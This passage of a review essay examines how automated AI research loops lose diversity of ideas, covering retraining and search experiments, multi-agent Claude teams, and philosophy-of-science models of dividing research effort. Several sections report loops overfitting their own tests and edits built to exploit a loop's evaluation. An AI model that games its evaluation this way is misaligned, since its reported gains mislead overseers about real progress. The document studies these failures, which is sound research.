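*Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems* (Mishra, 2026) measured the same system's topic diversity using 128 clusters of mathematics problems. The untrained model's questions fell into 89 clusters, and R-Zero's fell into 65. Entropy dropped from 4.96 to 3.71 bits, equivalent to going from about 31 equally common topics to 13. One cluster held 951 questions, nearly 50 times the average, and almost all of them asked for the smallest number *n* that makes one polynomial divisible by another.

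When Mishra rewarded questions from neglected clusters, the questions spread over 107 clusters. The solver's accuracy on MATH-500, a standard set of competition problems, was 81.0 percent, compared with 79.6 percent for R-Zero. The wider range of questions therefore helped slightly on that test.

R-Zero has no reliable checker and takes the solver's most common answer to each question as correct, so some of its later decline could come from training on wrong answers. Wrong answers are unlikely to explain all of it, because the version by Li and colleagues used the same kind of voting and kept improving for five rounds. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) cites a study that found stable self-play requires both control over what enters the training data and a reward tied to something real. If either is missing, self-play collapses by default. A proof checker provides such a reward but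 does little to control what enters the training data.

### Retraining a model on research results

Si and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to research. Their filter was the automated system described earlier, which they call the executor. They used it in two research environments, including the recipe experiment, which they call pre-training.

The other, called post-training, starts with code that uses GRPO to improve a model of 1.5 billion parameters at mathematics. The proposer has to suggest a better training method. Each idea gets the same training time, and its score is the highest accuracy the small model reaches on held-back problems. The unmodified code reaches 48.0 percent. To prevent cheating, the researchers kept the evaluation code in a separate file that the executor could not change.

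The proposer, Qwen3-30B, received the same prompt every time, containing the starting code and a request for improvements. In the post-training environment, it generated 256 ideas per round, each run on one processor. Over 40 rounds, the average accuracy rose from 0.253 to 0.343. The best accuracy in each round fluctuated without a clear upward trend.

The pattern was the same in the pre-training environment. The average reward rose from 0.194 to 0.246 over 68 rounds, but the best reward did not improve. In this environment, the number of proposals based on two simple ideas rose from 51 to 119 out of 128. Si and colleagues give no comparable count for post-training.

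The averages improved from a very low level. Even at the end, the average post-training idea scored well below the 48.0 percent that the unmodified code reached. Ideas that failed to run counted as zero, so a drop in failures may account for most of the improvement. In pre-training, it could explain the whole gain. The unmodified code would earn a reward of about 0.307 there, and if every idea that ran had matched it exactly, the averages would mean that 63 percent of ideas ran at the start and 80 percent at the end.

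### Why the simplest ideas won

Si and colleagues propose a similar explanation. Qwen3-30B writes out its reasoning before it states an idea, and this reasoning became much shorter during training. In the first 20 rounds, the ideas that followed the longest reasoning ran successfully less often than those that followed the shortest. The researchers think longer reasoning led to more complex ideas, which the coding model more often failed to implement, so the reward pushed Qwen3-30B toward shorter reasoning and simpler ideas.

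This is only a correlation, but another of their results supports it. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 implemented its own post-training ideas, 84 percent ran, compared with 42 percent when GPT-5 implemented Sonnet's ideas. An idea's chance of getting a score therefore depended heavily on which model wrote the code, even though accuracy was measured reliably once the code ran. If complex ideas fail more often in every round, the acceptance-rate rule predicts that they will disappear, however good they are.

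The ideas that took over had some value. One of them, averaging the model's weights over successive checkpoints, was part of the best pre-training recipe in the study. But that recipe combined it with several changes to the architecture and settings, and the retrained proposer no longer produced many ideas that could be combined with weight averaging.

The researchers tried three remedies, all in the post-training environment:

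- They added a random sample of earlier ideas and their results to the prompt. This made no significant difference in the early rounds.
- They added a reward for longer output. The reasoning stopped shrinking, but the total reward did not rise.
- They added a penalty for sharing words with ideas from the previous round. Similarity stayed level and accuracy generally rose, though not markedly faster than in the original run.

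These trials ended early, so they provide little evidence about what would have happened over 40 or 68 rounds. The third trial is the most encouraging because the ideas did not become more alike and accuracy did not fall. But it measured similarity by wording and looked back only one round, the same two weaknesses that Li and colleagues found in R-Zero's penalty.

### Searching without retraining

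Si and colleagues also ran an evolutionary search, the archive method described earlier, in the same two environments. They used Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, and each model wrote the code for its own ideas. Each run had ten rounds, with 50 ideas per round in post-training and 80 in pre-training.

The best results did improve in this setting. In post-training, Sonnet reached 69.4 percent, slightly above the 68.8 percent of the best student in a Stanford course that assigned the same problem. In pre-training, the search with GPT-5 clearly beat 240 independent ideas from the same model, so the improvement didn't come only from more attempts.

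The search also showed signs of narrowing. Sonnet found early that a simpler training rule beat GRPO in this setting, and it built on that finding in every later round. It reached its best result in the second round by carefully tuning the settings. GPT-5 also stopped improving early, and only Opus kept finding better ideas. About 41 percent of Sonnet's post-training ideas only adjusted existing settings, compared with 4 percent for Opus and 5 percent for GPT-5.

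The search and retraining experiments differed in more than method, so their results don't establish that search preserves good ideas and retraining destroys them. The search used much stronger models than Qwen3-30B. Its prompts also contained earlier successes, so new ideas could build on them, whereas the retrained model always started from the same code. A fair test would run both methods with the same model and prompts. The first of the three remedies came close by giving the retrained model some earlier results, but it ended too soon to settle the question.

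The retraining result comes from one fairly small proposer, with one prompt and one main training run in each environment. A single prompt probably encourages narrowing, because the model can earn a high reward by memorizing a few good answers. A proposer trained on hundreds of different research problems would have to learn something more general. Chance may also have influenced which ideas took over, and only repeated runs could show how much.

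The experiment also updated one model continuously on fresh ideas. It did not train a series of models on the accepted research of their predecessors, as the studies of model collapse did with text. The expert iteration by Gu and colleagues is closer to that design, and its best of 32 attempts kept improving for three rounds. But every task in it began with a proof that the model only had to shorten, while a research proposer also has to decide what to work on.

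## Research loops that narrow without retraining

After reinforcement learning changed its weights, the proposer in the recipe experiment by Si and colleagues mostly repeated two simple ideas. Research loops that never change the weights can narrow too. In these loops, the material the proposer works from changes from round to round: the current code, the record of earlier attempts and sometimes the findings of other agents.

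### A loop that keeps or reverts each edit

The most detailed evidence of narrowing with fixed weights comes from a study by He and colleagues of loops that edit training code. Their loop follows the design of Karpathy's autoresearch, and the main proposer was Claude Opus 4.7. In each round, the proposer reads the current code and a summary of the loop's history, describes one change and writes the code for it. The system then runs the new code for up to five minutes. If the score improves by more than a small margin for noise, the system keeps the change and the next round builds on it. Otherwise, the system reverts it.

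The four tasks were training a small language model from scratch, tuning a model to follow instructions, tuning a model on school mathematics, and improving a program that writes prompts for a model. Semantic diversity fell on all four, while surface diversity stayed flat.

Another measure of diversity is how similar each edit's description is to the closest match among 1.1 million abstracts of machine learning and computational linguistics papers. On the instruction task, the average similarity rose from 0.60 to 0.72 over 300 rounds, so the descriptions grew closer to published research. Similarity is only a rough guide to originality, because its correlation with human ratings of novelty was −0.47.

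The edits show the change more clearly. In one run of the first task, the edits accepted in the first 51 rounds included a new optimizer setting, a different normalization layer, a longer context and a change to regularization. By round 200, 74 percent of accepted edits on that task adjusted the optimizer or the learning-rate schedule. One late edit lengthened the warm-up, the opening phase when the learning rate rises, from 200 to 240 steps, and another edit 32 rounds later cut it to 220.

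The result held under other ways of sorting edits. A simple program that reads the code directly put the share of such late edits at 71 percent, and the entropy over kinds of edit also fell when people assigned the categories. On the instruction task, the same narrowing appeared with two other proposers, GPT-5.2 and Llama-3.3-70B, and with a different code-editing program. A single run of 1,000 rounds ended with an entropy of 0.94 nats, equivalent to about 2.6 equally common kinds of edit, compared with 3.3 kinds after 300 rounds in the main runs.

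### Gains that mostly stayed inside the loop

This narrowing would be harmless if the loop had found the kinds of edit that work best. To check, He and colleagues evaluated the improved code on related tests that the loop was not optimizing for. For example, they gave science questions and competition problems to the model tuned on school mathematics. By round 300, the gains inside the loop were 2.0 to 2.6 times as large as those on the outside tests.

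Some of the shortfall could arise just because the tests differ, but the outside tests can detect real improvements. When the researchers applied 12 improvements from published training recipes, an average of 93 percent of the gain carried over to the outside tests, compared with 11 percent for eight edits designed to exploit the loop's own test.

To measure how much the proposer's responses to feedback contributed, the researchers ran a random-search control that drew at random from a fixed set of 200 edits the proposer had written at the start, instead of asking it for new ideas. The table compares this control with the ordinary loop and with a loop modified to include their remedy, described below. The outside gains are the inside gains multiplied by the reported share that carried over. Gains are reductions in loss for the first task and percentage points for the others.

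| Task | Ordinary loop: inside | Outside | Random search: inside | Outside | With remedy: inside | Outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training from scratch | 0.142 | 0.058 | 0.073 | 0.057 | 0.139 | 0.108 |
| Following instructions | 8.9 | 4.1 | 4.1 | 3.3 | 8.8 | 7.0 |
| School mathematics | 11.7 | 4.4 | 5.6 | 4.1 | 11.5 | 8.5 |
| Writing prompts | 9.4 | 4.6 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 9.3 | 7.6 |

Random search achieved about half of the ordinary loop's gain inside the loop, but between 81 and 98 percent of its gain outside it. Up to 300 rounds of adapting to feedback therefore added little that was useful outside the loop. This comparison can't show that narrowing was the reason, because random search differs from the ordinary loop both in drawing on a fixed range of edits and in not learning what the test rewards.

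Raising the sampling temperature, which makes a model's output more random, barely helped. Going from 0.7 to 1.2 reduced the average loss of semantic clusters between rounds 60 and 300 from 68 percent to 61 percent, and raised the share of the gain that carried over by only two or three percentage points. He and colleagues had expected this because they thought a higher temperature would vary the edits within each kind without changing the proposer's preference for certain kinds.

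### A remedy with three parts

Their remedy leaves the proposer's weights alone and changes which of its ideas the loop tests and keeps. It has three parts:

- **Category reweighting.** The proposer writes eight candidate edits, and the loop picks one at random, with more weight on kinds that have been rare among recent accepted edits. If a kind has share *p* of those edits, each candidate of that kind gets weight 1/*p*. Suppose that half of the recent edits changed the schedule and 5 percent changed the data. In a batch of seven schedule edits and one data edit, the data edit then has a 59 percent chance of being the one tested.
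- **Memory of past edits.** The loop stores embeddings of the last 200 accepted descriptions and discards any candidate whose cosine similarity to one of them exceeds 0.85.
- **Audit gate.** Every ten rounds, the loop compares its gain on its own test with its gain on an outside test. If the gap is too large, it returns to the last version of the code with an acceptable gap. The proposer learns that this has happened but never sees the outside scores.

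The researchers tested the parts separately and together. The table gives averages over the four tasks after 300 rounds.

| Parts in use | Loss of semantic clusters (%) | Gain carried over to the audit tests (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68 | 44 |
| Category reweighting | 46 | 58 |
| Memory | 39 | 61 |
| Audit gate | 55 | 67 |
| Reweighting and memory | 28 | 71 |
| All three | 21 | 79 |

Combining reweighting with memory is the most informative case because it used no outside test. The share of the gain that carried over still rose from 44 to 71 percent, while the gain inside the loop stayed within 2 percent of the ordinary loop's. This is good evidence that a wider range of edits made the improvements more general. The audit gate alone raised that share almost as much but did little to prevent narrowing.

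Since the full remedy uses the audit tests, its score on them could overstate how well it works. The researchers therefore kept another set of tests that no part of the loop used. About 74 percent of the full remedy's gain carried over to these tests, compared with 41 percent of the ordinary loop's gain.

The researchers expected reweighting to protect clusters better than memory would, because they saw the proposer's habits as the root of the problem, but memory did better. However, memory may have had an advantage on this measure, since it and the cluster count both rely on embeddings of the edit descriptions.

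### Nine agents with the same or different starting points

Loops with several agents can also narrow when all the agents settle on the same approach. Wen, Qiu and colleagues studied this in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026) using weak-to-strong supervision, which means training a strong model using only labels from a weaker one. A method scores 0 if the strong model ends up no better than its weak teacher, and 1 if it does as well as it would have with correct labels.

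Each team had nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents working on the problem in parallel. Each agent had its own workspace but could share findings on a forum and copy code from the others. In one team, the agents chose their own directions from the start. In another, each agent received a different, deliberately vague suggestion. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, one suggestion was to use interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, and another was to reweight the training data.

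Claude then sorted every idea into one of eleven families, such as self-training (in which a model learns from its own predictions), data filtering and changes to the loss function. At each point in the run, the researchers calculated the Shannon entropy of the active agents' distribution across these families. With nine agents, the entropy is highest when each works in a different family, at log₂ 9, or about 3.2 bits.

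The undirected agents quickly concentrated on a few families, especially self-training, and their entropy collapsed. The agents with different suggestions stayed spread out and improved faster, reaching a score of 0.97 after five days (800 agent-hours in total). Two human researchers had reached 0.23 after seven days of tuning earlier methods, and Anthropic says the undirected team scored almost three times that.

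The difference in scores is large, but the comparison involved only one team of each type on one problem, so part of it could be luck. The difference in entropy was also partly built in, since an agent told to reweight data, for example, starts in or near the family called confidence weighting. The researchers did learn that the agents did not all abandon their assigned directions once they could see which methods were scoring well.

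### A follow-up with human-written ideas

A second Anthropic study, from August 2026, seems to contradict this result. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents develop training methods to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models, including sycophancy (agreeing with users even when they are wrong). A method's score was based on how much of the gap it closed between the untrained model and a perfect result on several benchmarks.

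The researchers collected 30 ideas from 28 people with experience in AI safety research. They compared 30 runs that each started from one of these ideas with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. The two sets of runs reached similar scores.

All five agents in a team received the same human idea, so that comparison doesn't test whether different starting points help. A smaller experiment tested this with jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into helping with harmful requests. Seven teams received no human idea, seven received one idea shared by all five agents, and seven received five different ideas, one per agent.

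Giving teams different ideas didn't help here either. The three groups' average scores stayed within one another's margins of error throughout, and the teams without human ideas finished slightly ahead. The researchers measured diversity by sorting methods into eight families and calculating the entropy over eleven consecutive methods at a time. Teams with five ideas started at 1.9 bits and teams with one shared idea at 1.5, but the difference disappeared within about 20 methods. In the second half of the run, all three groups were near 0.4 bits, roughly the entropy when 92 percent of methods belong to one family and 8 percent to another.

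The follow-up is better replicated than the April comparison, with seven teams of each type instead of one. But it also differs in ways that could explain the opposite result:

- The human ideas added little variety. Five different ideas raised the starting entropy by only 0.4 bits, while the April suggestions pointed agents towards clearly different kinds of method.
- The human ideas were detailed proposals. The instructions told agents to implement the idea faithfully first, then improve it, and to switch if another mechanism clearly won after a fair trial. The April suggestions left each agent to invent its own methods within a broad direction.
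- All the August agents read a shared survey of existing methods and saw a leaderboard. Jailbreaks already had well-known remedies, whereas the earlier methods tried on the April problem had recovered less than a quarter of the gap.

The two studies also used different Claude models and team sizes. Together they suggest that different starting points can keep agents pursuing different ideas on some problems, but that modest initial differences may not last. A direct test would repeat the April suggestions with several teams on both problems.

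### Habits the proposer starts with

A research loop could narrow even with fixed weights for at least four reasons: the proposing model tends to favor certain ideas, the accepted work it sees influences its proposals, agents copy one another, or good options really are scarce.

There is clear evidence of strong habits in the research ideas Claude proposes. During development, Wen and colleagues had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas before any agent ran an experiment, and the pool was already heavily skewed towards self-training. Extra rounds of sampling, checking and debate reduced the skew but did not remove it.

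The agents' choice of methods also depended on the problem. In the August study, 98 percent of methods for the sycophancy problem trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, following a published technique, and 95 percent of those for power seeking trained it on pairs of better and worse answers. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the dominant literature on each problem. But the agents were not completely tied to that literature, and on two of the ten problems they switched to a different main training method around the middle of the run, after it performed better.

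Habits alone explain why a loop starts out narrow, but not why it keeps narrowing. A proposer with fixed weights and an unchanging prompt draws its ideas from the same distribution in every round. If the range of its ideas keeps shrinking, its input must be changing.

### Accepted work in the prompt and in the code

He and colleagues suggest that the loop narrows because the history in the prompt changes. That history includes the accepted edits, which the proposer imitates, so the next batch contains more of whatever the filter tends to accept. This is the acceptance-rate rule described earlier, with imitation in place of retraining.

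One difference from retraining is that the model's original habits remain in its weights. These habits could keep each research direction's share above some minimum, much as original data do in retraining. No one has measured such a minimum in a real loop, and the 1,000-round run suggests that any minimum there may be low.

A more direct test is to remove the history. Cai, Ziakas and colleagues (2026), in *Fork-and-Flush*, studied agents that work for hours or days on tasks such as packing shapes or scheduling jobs. At intervals, they erased an agent's conversation history but kept its files. They also tried forking, which means running several copies of the agent from the same point and continuing with the one that scores best. Across 11 tasks, with scores rescaled so that different tasks could be averaged, the results for the same computing budget were:

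| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| One uninterrupted run | 0.45 |
| Erasing the history | 0.55 |
| Forking | 0.57 |
| Both | 0.71 |

Erasing the agents' conversation history helped even though their weights stayed the same, which suggests that the history had been limiting them. The agents already replaced old conversation with summaries periodically, so shortening the history was evidently not enough.

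Files alone can also narrow an agent's search, because an agent that inherits a working program can easily continue along the same lines without any record of how the program came about. In one shape-packing run, Cai and colleagues started four copies from the same files with no conversation history. Three stayed close to the existing solution. The fourth made a jump about ten times as large as any that uninterrupted runs made after the first quarter of their budget, and that jump led to a better result.

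The rule for accepting changes makes narrowing more likely. Safdar and Saadeldin (2026), in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, followed one agent through about 100 experiments on the design of an image classifier. The loop kept a change only if it immediately beat the best design so far, so an approach that needed two or three changes to produce an improvement had little chance of being kept. In the later phases, every proposal extended the current best design, and the agent never returned to a discarded branch.

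Near the end, the agent adopted a more efficient form of attention, the mechanism by which the model relates parts of its input to one another. Its next five proposals were small variations on this, and all failed. In its notes, the agent recommended a "pivot to a fundamentally different operator family", but its next proposal was usually another variation. Safdar and Saadeldin attribute most of this caution to the acceptance rule and some to the agent's reluctance to try bold ideas after a failure. They had only one run, so they could not measure the two effects separately.

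These results weaken the case for blaming retraining whenever a loop narrows. If a retrained proposer also sees its past successes, its prompt could be causing the narrowing. That explanation doesn't apply to the main experiment by Si and colleagues, because the proposer received the same prompt in every round and earlier ideas could affect it only through its weights. Retraining and the prompt can therefore each narrow a proposer independently. Comparing the size of the two effects would require running the same proposer on the same task with and without weight updates and measuring the range of its ideas. Nobody seems to have done this for research ideas.

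### Copying between agents

Agents that read one another's results may all move to whichever method is ahead. But loops can also narrow without copying, as the single-agent loops studied by He and colleagues and by Safdar and Saadeldin did. Both teams in the April study shared their findings, and the one with different starting points stayed diverse, so sharing doesn't always cause narrowing.

Copying could still speed up narrowing once agents have similar ideas. In one relevant test from the August study, Chen and colleagues removed the forum and leaderboard from a team working on sycophancy. After 150 methods, the team's best one closed 17.1 percent of the gap, compared with 23.3 percent for a team that could share. Sharing may therefore have helped the agents build on good methods. However, each figure comes from a single run, and repeated runs of the same set-up differed by more than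 these two teams did. Chen and colleagues also compared only scores, so the test can't show whether the isolated agents had a wider range of ideas.

### Running out of good options

A loop could also narrow because the other options are worse or have stopped producing improvements. Comparing independent runs can test this. Cai and colleagues ran the same agent eight times on one programming task, and its best scores ranged from 68.3 to 100.0. The runs stayed on long plateaus at different scores, even after much more computation. The lower-scoring runs had not exhausted the good options, because other runs had found better ones.

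In another example, only six changes helped in the last 29 experiments of the image-classifier agent's first phase, by an average of 0.17 percentage points. Safdar and Saadeldin then gave the agent access to research papers and explicitly allowed it to change the code itself. The share of proposals that changed the code rose from 5 to 76 percent, and the best accuracy rose from 95.1 to 96.6 percent. The model was the same throughout. The agent had nearly exhausted the settings it was adjusting, but there were still improvements to find elsewhere. Since the researchers changed several things at once, it isn't clear whether the papers or the new permission mattered more.

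The remedy by He and colleagues, which forced the loop to try edits other than optimizer and schedule changes, also suggests that those other kinds had not been exhausted. Gains inside the loop were nearly the same with the remedy, and gains outside it were 1.7 to 1.9 times as large. If only optimizer and schedule edits had still been worth making, the loop's gains should have fallen.

Forcing novelty doesn't always produce better methods. In two further runs, Chen and colleagues allowed agents to test only methods that a judge model rated sufficiently surprising. On sycophancy, the best method closed 34 percent of the gap, compared with 23 percent without the restriction. On power seeking, both figures were 41 percent. In a separate test that simulated conversations with users, the novel method did much better on power seeking and worse on sycophancy.

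The jailbreak experiment is the best candidate for justified convergence. All three groups of teams ended up almost entirely in one family of methods, whatever their starting ideas, and those that started with more variety did no better. This could have happened because that family was the best available, or because all the agents shared the same habits and never gave the alternatives enough time.

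## When narrowing is a loss and when it is progress

A research loop that finds good methods should spend fewer experiments on bad ones. In 1774, almost every chemist in Europe explained burning by phlogiston, a substance that burning things supposedly gave off. By 1804, chemists had abandoned the theory, as Kitcher (1990) recounts in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*. This narrowing improved chemistry. A fall in diversity alone therefore can't establish the fourth premise, that some of the directions a loop loses were worth more than those it kept.

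### Three checks on a narrowing loop

If a loop drops research directions and its best result keeps improving, it has probably moved effort to more productive ones. If the average rises while the best stays flat, as in the retraining experiment by Si and colleagues, the loop may only have learned to avoid failures. A flat best result doesn't prove harm, because there may be nothing better to find, but in that experiment much faster human recipes existed.

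The improvement should also hold on fresh tests, because the top score in a large batch is partly luck. If 100 ideas are all worthless and the measurement error has a standard deviation of 1, the highest score will still average about 2.5. A loop can also adapt to the quirks of its own test. This is probably why, in the ordinary loops that He and colleagues studied, less than half of the gain carried over to outside tests.

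The third check is whether the dropped directions had a fair trial. If each idea in a direction has a 10 percent chance of success, five attempts will all fail 59 percent of the time. It takes 29 attempts to bring the chance that they all fail below 5 percent. Each attempt must also test the idea itself, which it doesn't if the code crashes.

Even a large trial can be unfair. In 1954, the gastroenterologist Palmer examined stomach biopsies from more than 1,000 patients, found no bacteria living there, and concluded that earlier sightings were contamination. But Palmer used a stain that shows *Helicobacter pylori* poorly, so more biopsies with it would not have helped. Warren and Marshall later showed that this bacterium causes most peptic ulcers, and won a Nobel Prize for it in 2005. Philosophers disagree about how much Palmer's study held the field back.

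### The average gain and the best gain

Consider two batches of 100 proposals. In the first, every idea is safe and gains 1. In the second, 95 ordinary ideas gain 0.5 each, and five bold ideas each have a 10 percent chance of gaining 10 and otherwise gain nothing. The second batch has an average of

(95 × 0.5 + 5 × 0.1 × 10) / 100 = 0.525

At least one bold idea succeeds with probability 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 percent. Otherwise the best gain is 0.5, so the expected best is

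0.41 × 10 + 0.59 × 0.5 ≈ 4.4

The table adds two batches that combine safe and bold ideas.

| Batch | Average gain | Expected best gain |
|---|---|---|
| 100 safe ideas | 1 | 1 |
| 95 ordinary, 5 bold | 0.525 | 4.39 |
| 95 safe, 5 bold | 1 | 4.69 |
| 95 safe, 5 bold with a 9 percent chance | 0.995 | 4.38 |

A laboratory that picks the proposer with the higher average will pick the safe proposer and lose the five bold ideas along with the 95 ordinary ones. Reinforcement learning scores ideas individually, so its effect is less obvious. A bold idea gains 1 on average, twice as much as an ordinary one, so training based only on gains would favour it at first. That advantage disappears once the proposer learns to write safe ideas. If a bold idea's chance of success is 9 percent instead of 10, training will gradually replace the bold ideas with safe ones. This raises the average by 0.005 and lowers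 the expected best from 4.38 to 1.

Some training methods remove bold ideas even when those ideas score higher on average than ordinary ones. In its usual form, GRPO subtracts the batch average from each score and divides the result by the batch's standard deviation. In the second batch, there is a 59 percent chance that all five bold ideas fail. The scores are then nearly identical, so the standard deviation is tiny and each failure counts as −4.4. When one bold idea succeeds, its large gain raises the standard deviation, so the success counts as only +9.9. Averaged over all possible outcomes, a bold idea receives about −1.9, so training makes bold ideas less likely. A filter that accepts any idea with a positive gain removes bold ideas even faster. It accepts every ordinary idea but only a tenth of the bold ones, which cuts the bold share from 5 percent to about 0.5 percent in one round.

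The safe batch is still the right choice in some situations. If the laboratory will use all 100 ideas, perhaps as fixes for 100 separate problems, the safe batch gains 100 in total and the second batch gains 52.5. The safe batch is also slightly better if there is only enough money to test ten ideas picked at random, because the expected best from the second batch is 0.97. With 11 tests, it rises to 1.01.

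Risk matters too. A laboratory with one chance to get a result has a 59 percent chance of gaining only 0.5 from the second batch. Over ten rounds with new bold ideas each time, the chance that none succeeds falls to 0.5 percent. A high expected value for the best idea is of little use if failures are dangerous or the filter can't identify a success.

### Dividing researchers between two methods

Philosophers of science have studied a similar problem in human research. Kitcher imagines chemists trying to find the structure of an important molecule, either by X-ray crystallography or by building models through guesswork. They all agree that crystallography is more promising, so they all choose it. If model-building was the only method that would have worked, they never find the structure.

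Suppose that *N* chemists are available and that method *i* succeeds with probability

*p*ᵢ(1 − e^(−*kn*))

when *n* of them use it. Here *p*ᵢ is the method's chance of success with unlimited effort, and *k* measures how quickly extra people help. Kitcher assumes for simplicity that at most one of the methods can succeed. The best number to assign to the first method is then

*n* = (*kN* + ln *p*₁ − ln *p*₂) / 2*k*

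It pays to divide the group whenever ln *p*₁ − ln *p*₂ < *kN*.

For example, let *N* = 100, *k* = 0.1, *p*₁ = 0.6 and *p*₂ = 0.3. If everyone uses the better method, the chance of success is 60 percent. With 53 people on the better method and 47 on the other, it is 89 percent, because those 47 would have added almost nothing to the better method. But if *k* is only 0.005, the better method is far from saturated and everyone should work on it. Kitcher reaches a similar conclusion for methods that need a critical mass of people. If the better method needs everyone to reach its potential, dividing the group is a mistake.

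Ambition can lead researchers to divide themselves well between methods without anyone planning it. Suppose everyone using the successful method has an equal chance of winning a prize. A chemist in a crowded group may then improve their odds by moving to a smaller one, even if its method is less promising. In the example, people stop switching when 68 are on the first method and 32 on the second, and the chance of success is still 89 percent.

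*The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (Strevens, 2003) gives a related explanation of why science rewards whoever makes a discovery first and gives almost nothing to those who come close. It argues that the rule distributes resources among research programmes in a way that benefits society. But *Novelty versus Replicability* (2017) argues that the defence by Kitcher and Strevens depends on findings being replicable, and that the priority rule itself discourages replication. Rewarding whoever is first may therefore sustain different research directions while weakening the check on whether gains hold up.

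### Giving up a method too soon

Kitcher's chemists know each method's prospects in advance. *The Epistemic Division of Labor Revisited* (Thoma, 2014) describes a model by Zollman (2010) in which scientists have to learn how well two treatments work by using them. Each scientist uses whichever treatment currently looks better and updates that opinion based on their own and their colleagues' results. A run of unlucky results can make everyone abandon the better treatment, and then nobody produces the evidence that would correct the mistake.

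The risk of keeping a worse research direction is large when a loop tries each direction only a few times. Suppose one direction succeeds 60 percent of the time and another succeeds 50 percent of the time, and a loop tries each ten times and keeps the one with more successes. The worse direction gets more successes about 25 percent of the time. With 100 tries each, this happens about 7 percent of the time.

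In Zollman's simulations, groups settled on the better treatment more often when each scientist saw only two neighbours' results than when everyone saw all the results. Slower communication gave the group more time to test both treatments. Stubborn initial opinions had a similar benefit, but combined with poor communication they could prevent agreement altogether. Diversity has to last long enough for the group to compare the treatments fairly, and then end. Wu and O'Connor (2022), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, likewise warn that mechanisms keeping scientists on different approaches can do harm by delaying agreement on a successful one.

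### Searching a landscape of approaches

Two methods are too few to represent a whole research topic. *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Weisberg and Muldoon, 2009) models a topic as a 101 by 101 grid of possible approaches, with similar approaches next to each other. The height of each square represents the importance of what scientists would learn with that approach. Most of the grid is flat, but it has two hills.

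Weisberg and Muldoon compared three kinds of simulated scientist. Controls climb uphill and ignore everyone else, followers prefer squares that others have already visited, and mavericks avoid those squares. Ten mavericks found both peaks in 99 percent of runs, while ten followers never did. Adding ten mavericks to 400 followers raised the share of important squares that the group explored from 17 to 28 percent. They concluded that mavericks stimulate followers and that a mixture of the two is valuable.

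*Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson, 2015) attributes much of this to programming errors. Isolated followers got stuck moving back and forth between two squares, and controls on flat ground stood still 98 percent of the time. After corrections, ten followers found both peaks in 79 percent of runs, ten mavericks in 75 percent, and ten controls in every run. Adding mavericks still helped a mixed group, but only because of what the mavericks themselves found.

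Alexander and colleagues also point out that scientists can work on different approaches even if they all choose an approach in the same way. In one of their simulations, every agent followed the same rule of turning away from any colleague who came too close and occasionally guessing the direction of the nearest peak. With 100 such agents, the median time to find both peaks was 37 steps, compared with 54 for mavericks.

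Thoma defends the mixed group with a different model. Explorers look for squares far from everyone else's work, and extractors look for unvisited squares next to the best existing work. When scientists could see and move only one square at a time, groups made up only of explorers did best. With a range of three squares or more, mixed groups did best, because extractors could find and follow up the explorers' discoveries. At a range of ten squares, extractors found more than four times as much per head as explorers. With no limit on range, mixed groups still did best, but extractors neglected the lower hill once somebody had found the higher one.

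These results depend heavily on how the models are set up. *Epistemic Landscapes Reloaded* (2018) reproduced Weisberg and Muldoon's results in another programming language, but found that small changes to the agents' rules can have important effects. According to *Value of cognitive diversity in science* (Pöyhönen, 2016), diversity and learning from others help only when problems are hard enough. Alexander and colleagues found that copying others' successful changes sped up progress when similar approaches had similar value, but made no difference when the values were random. Nobody knows the shape of a real research landscape in advance, so the models are more useful for showing how narrowing could do harm than for predicting how much diversity a loop needs.

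### What carries over to copies of one model

Kitcher's assumption that everyone judges methods alike fits copies of one model even better than it fits people. If 100 copies see the same evidence and each chooses the most promising method, most will choose the same one.

A laboratory can restore diversity without using 100 different models. Weisberg and Muldoon note that a mixed population is equivalent to identical agents that each choose a strategy at random with the right probabilities. A laboratory can also assign copies of one model to different methods, which is far easier than assigning chemists. This works only if the copies keep using their assigned methods, and in the jailbreak experiment by Chen and colleagues they soon converged anyway.

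Other assumptions don't carry over to copies of a model. Copies have no careers, so crowding makes a method less attractive to them only if the reward is designed to have that effect, and the reward in the recipe experiment was not. Kitcher's formula also assumes that each extra person adds something. Copies repeat one another, so the fiftieth copy on a method probably adds less than the fiftieth chemist would. This strengthens the case for dividing copies between methods, but if the model has a habit that rules out the right approach, the copies on the second method may all miss it too.

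Retraining creates a further difference from Thoma's model, in which an explorer stays an explorer however little it finds. Much of an explorer's value in that model comes from what extractors later find nearby, which a reward for each agent's own discoveries would not count. Thoma suggests that grants and fame may persuade some human scientists to explore despite the lower return. A loop that rewards each proposal only for its own score offers no such incentive, so retraining would turn its explorers into extractors.

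### Directions that depend on a later discovery

The hills in these landscapes never move, but in real research a discovery in one direction can change the value of another. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysical calculations seemed to show that the forces needed to move continents were impossibly large. Alexander du Toit and a few other geologists kept working on Wegener's theory of continental drift anyway. Most geologists did not accept that continents move until the 1960s, after studies of the sea floor had suggested how this could happen. Kitcher argues that the field was better off with this minority than without it, even if the evidence at the time was against the theory.

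A change to a training recipe could similarly fail with today's optimizer and work well with a later one. This kind of loss can happen even when all three checks pass, meaning that the best result keeps improving, the gains hold on fresh tests, and the dropped direction had a fair trial under the conditions at the time.

Keeping such a direction alive can take few proposals. Suppose the discovery it depends on has a 1 percent chance of arriving in each round, so the average wait is 100 rounds. Reserving one proposal in every batch of 100 then uses about 100 proposals, or one full batch. If the discovery has a one-in-20 chance of making the direction valuable, the reserved place is worthwhile when that value would exceed the value of about 20 ordinary batches. A loop can't do this for every direction, since 100 of them would fill the whole batch.

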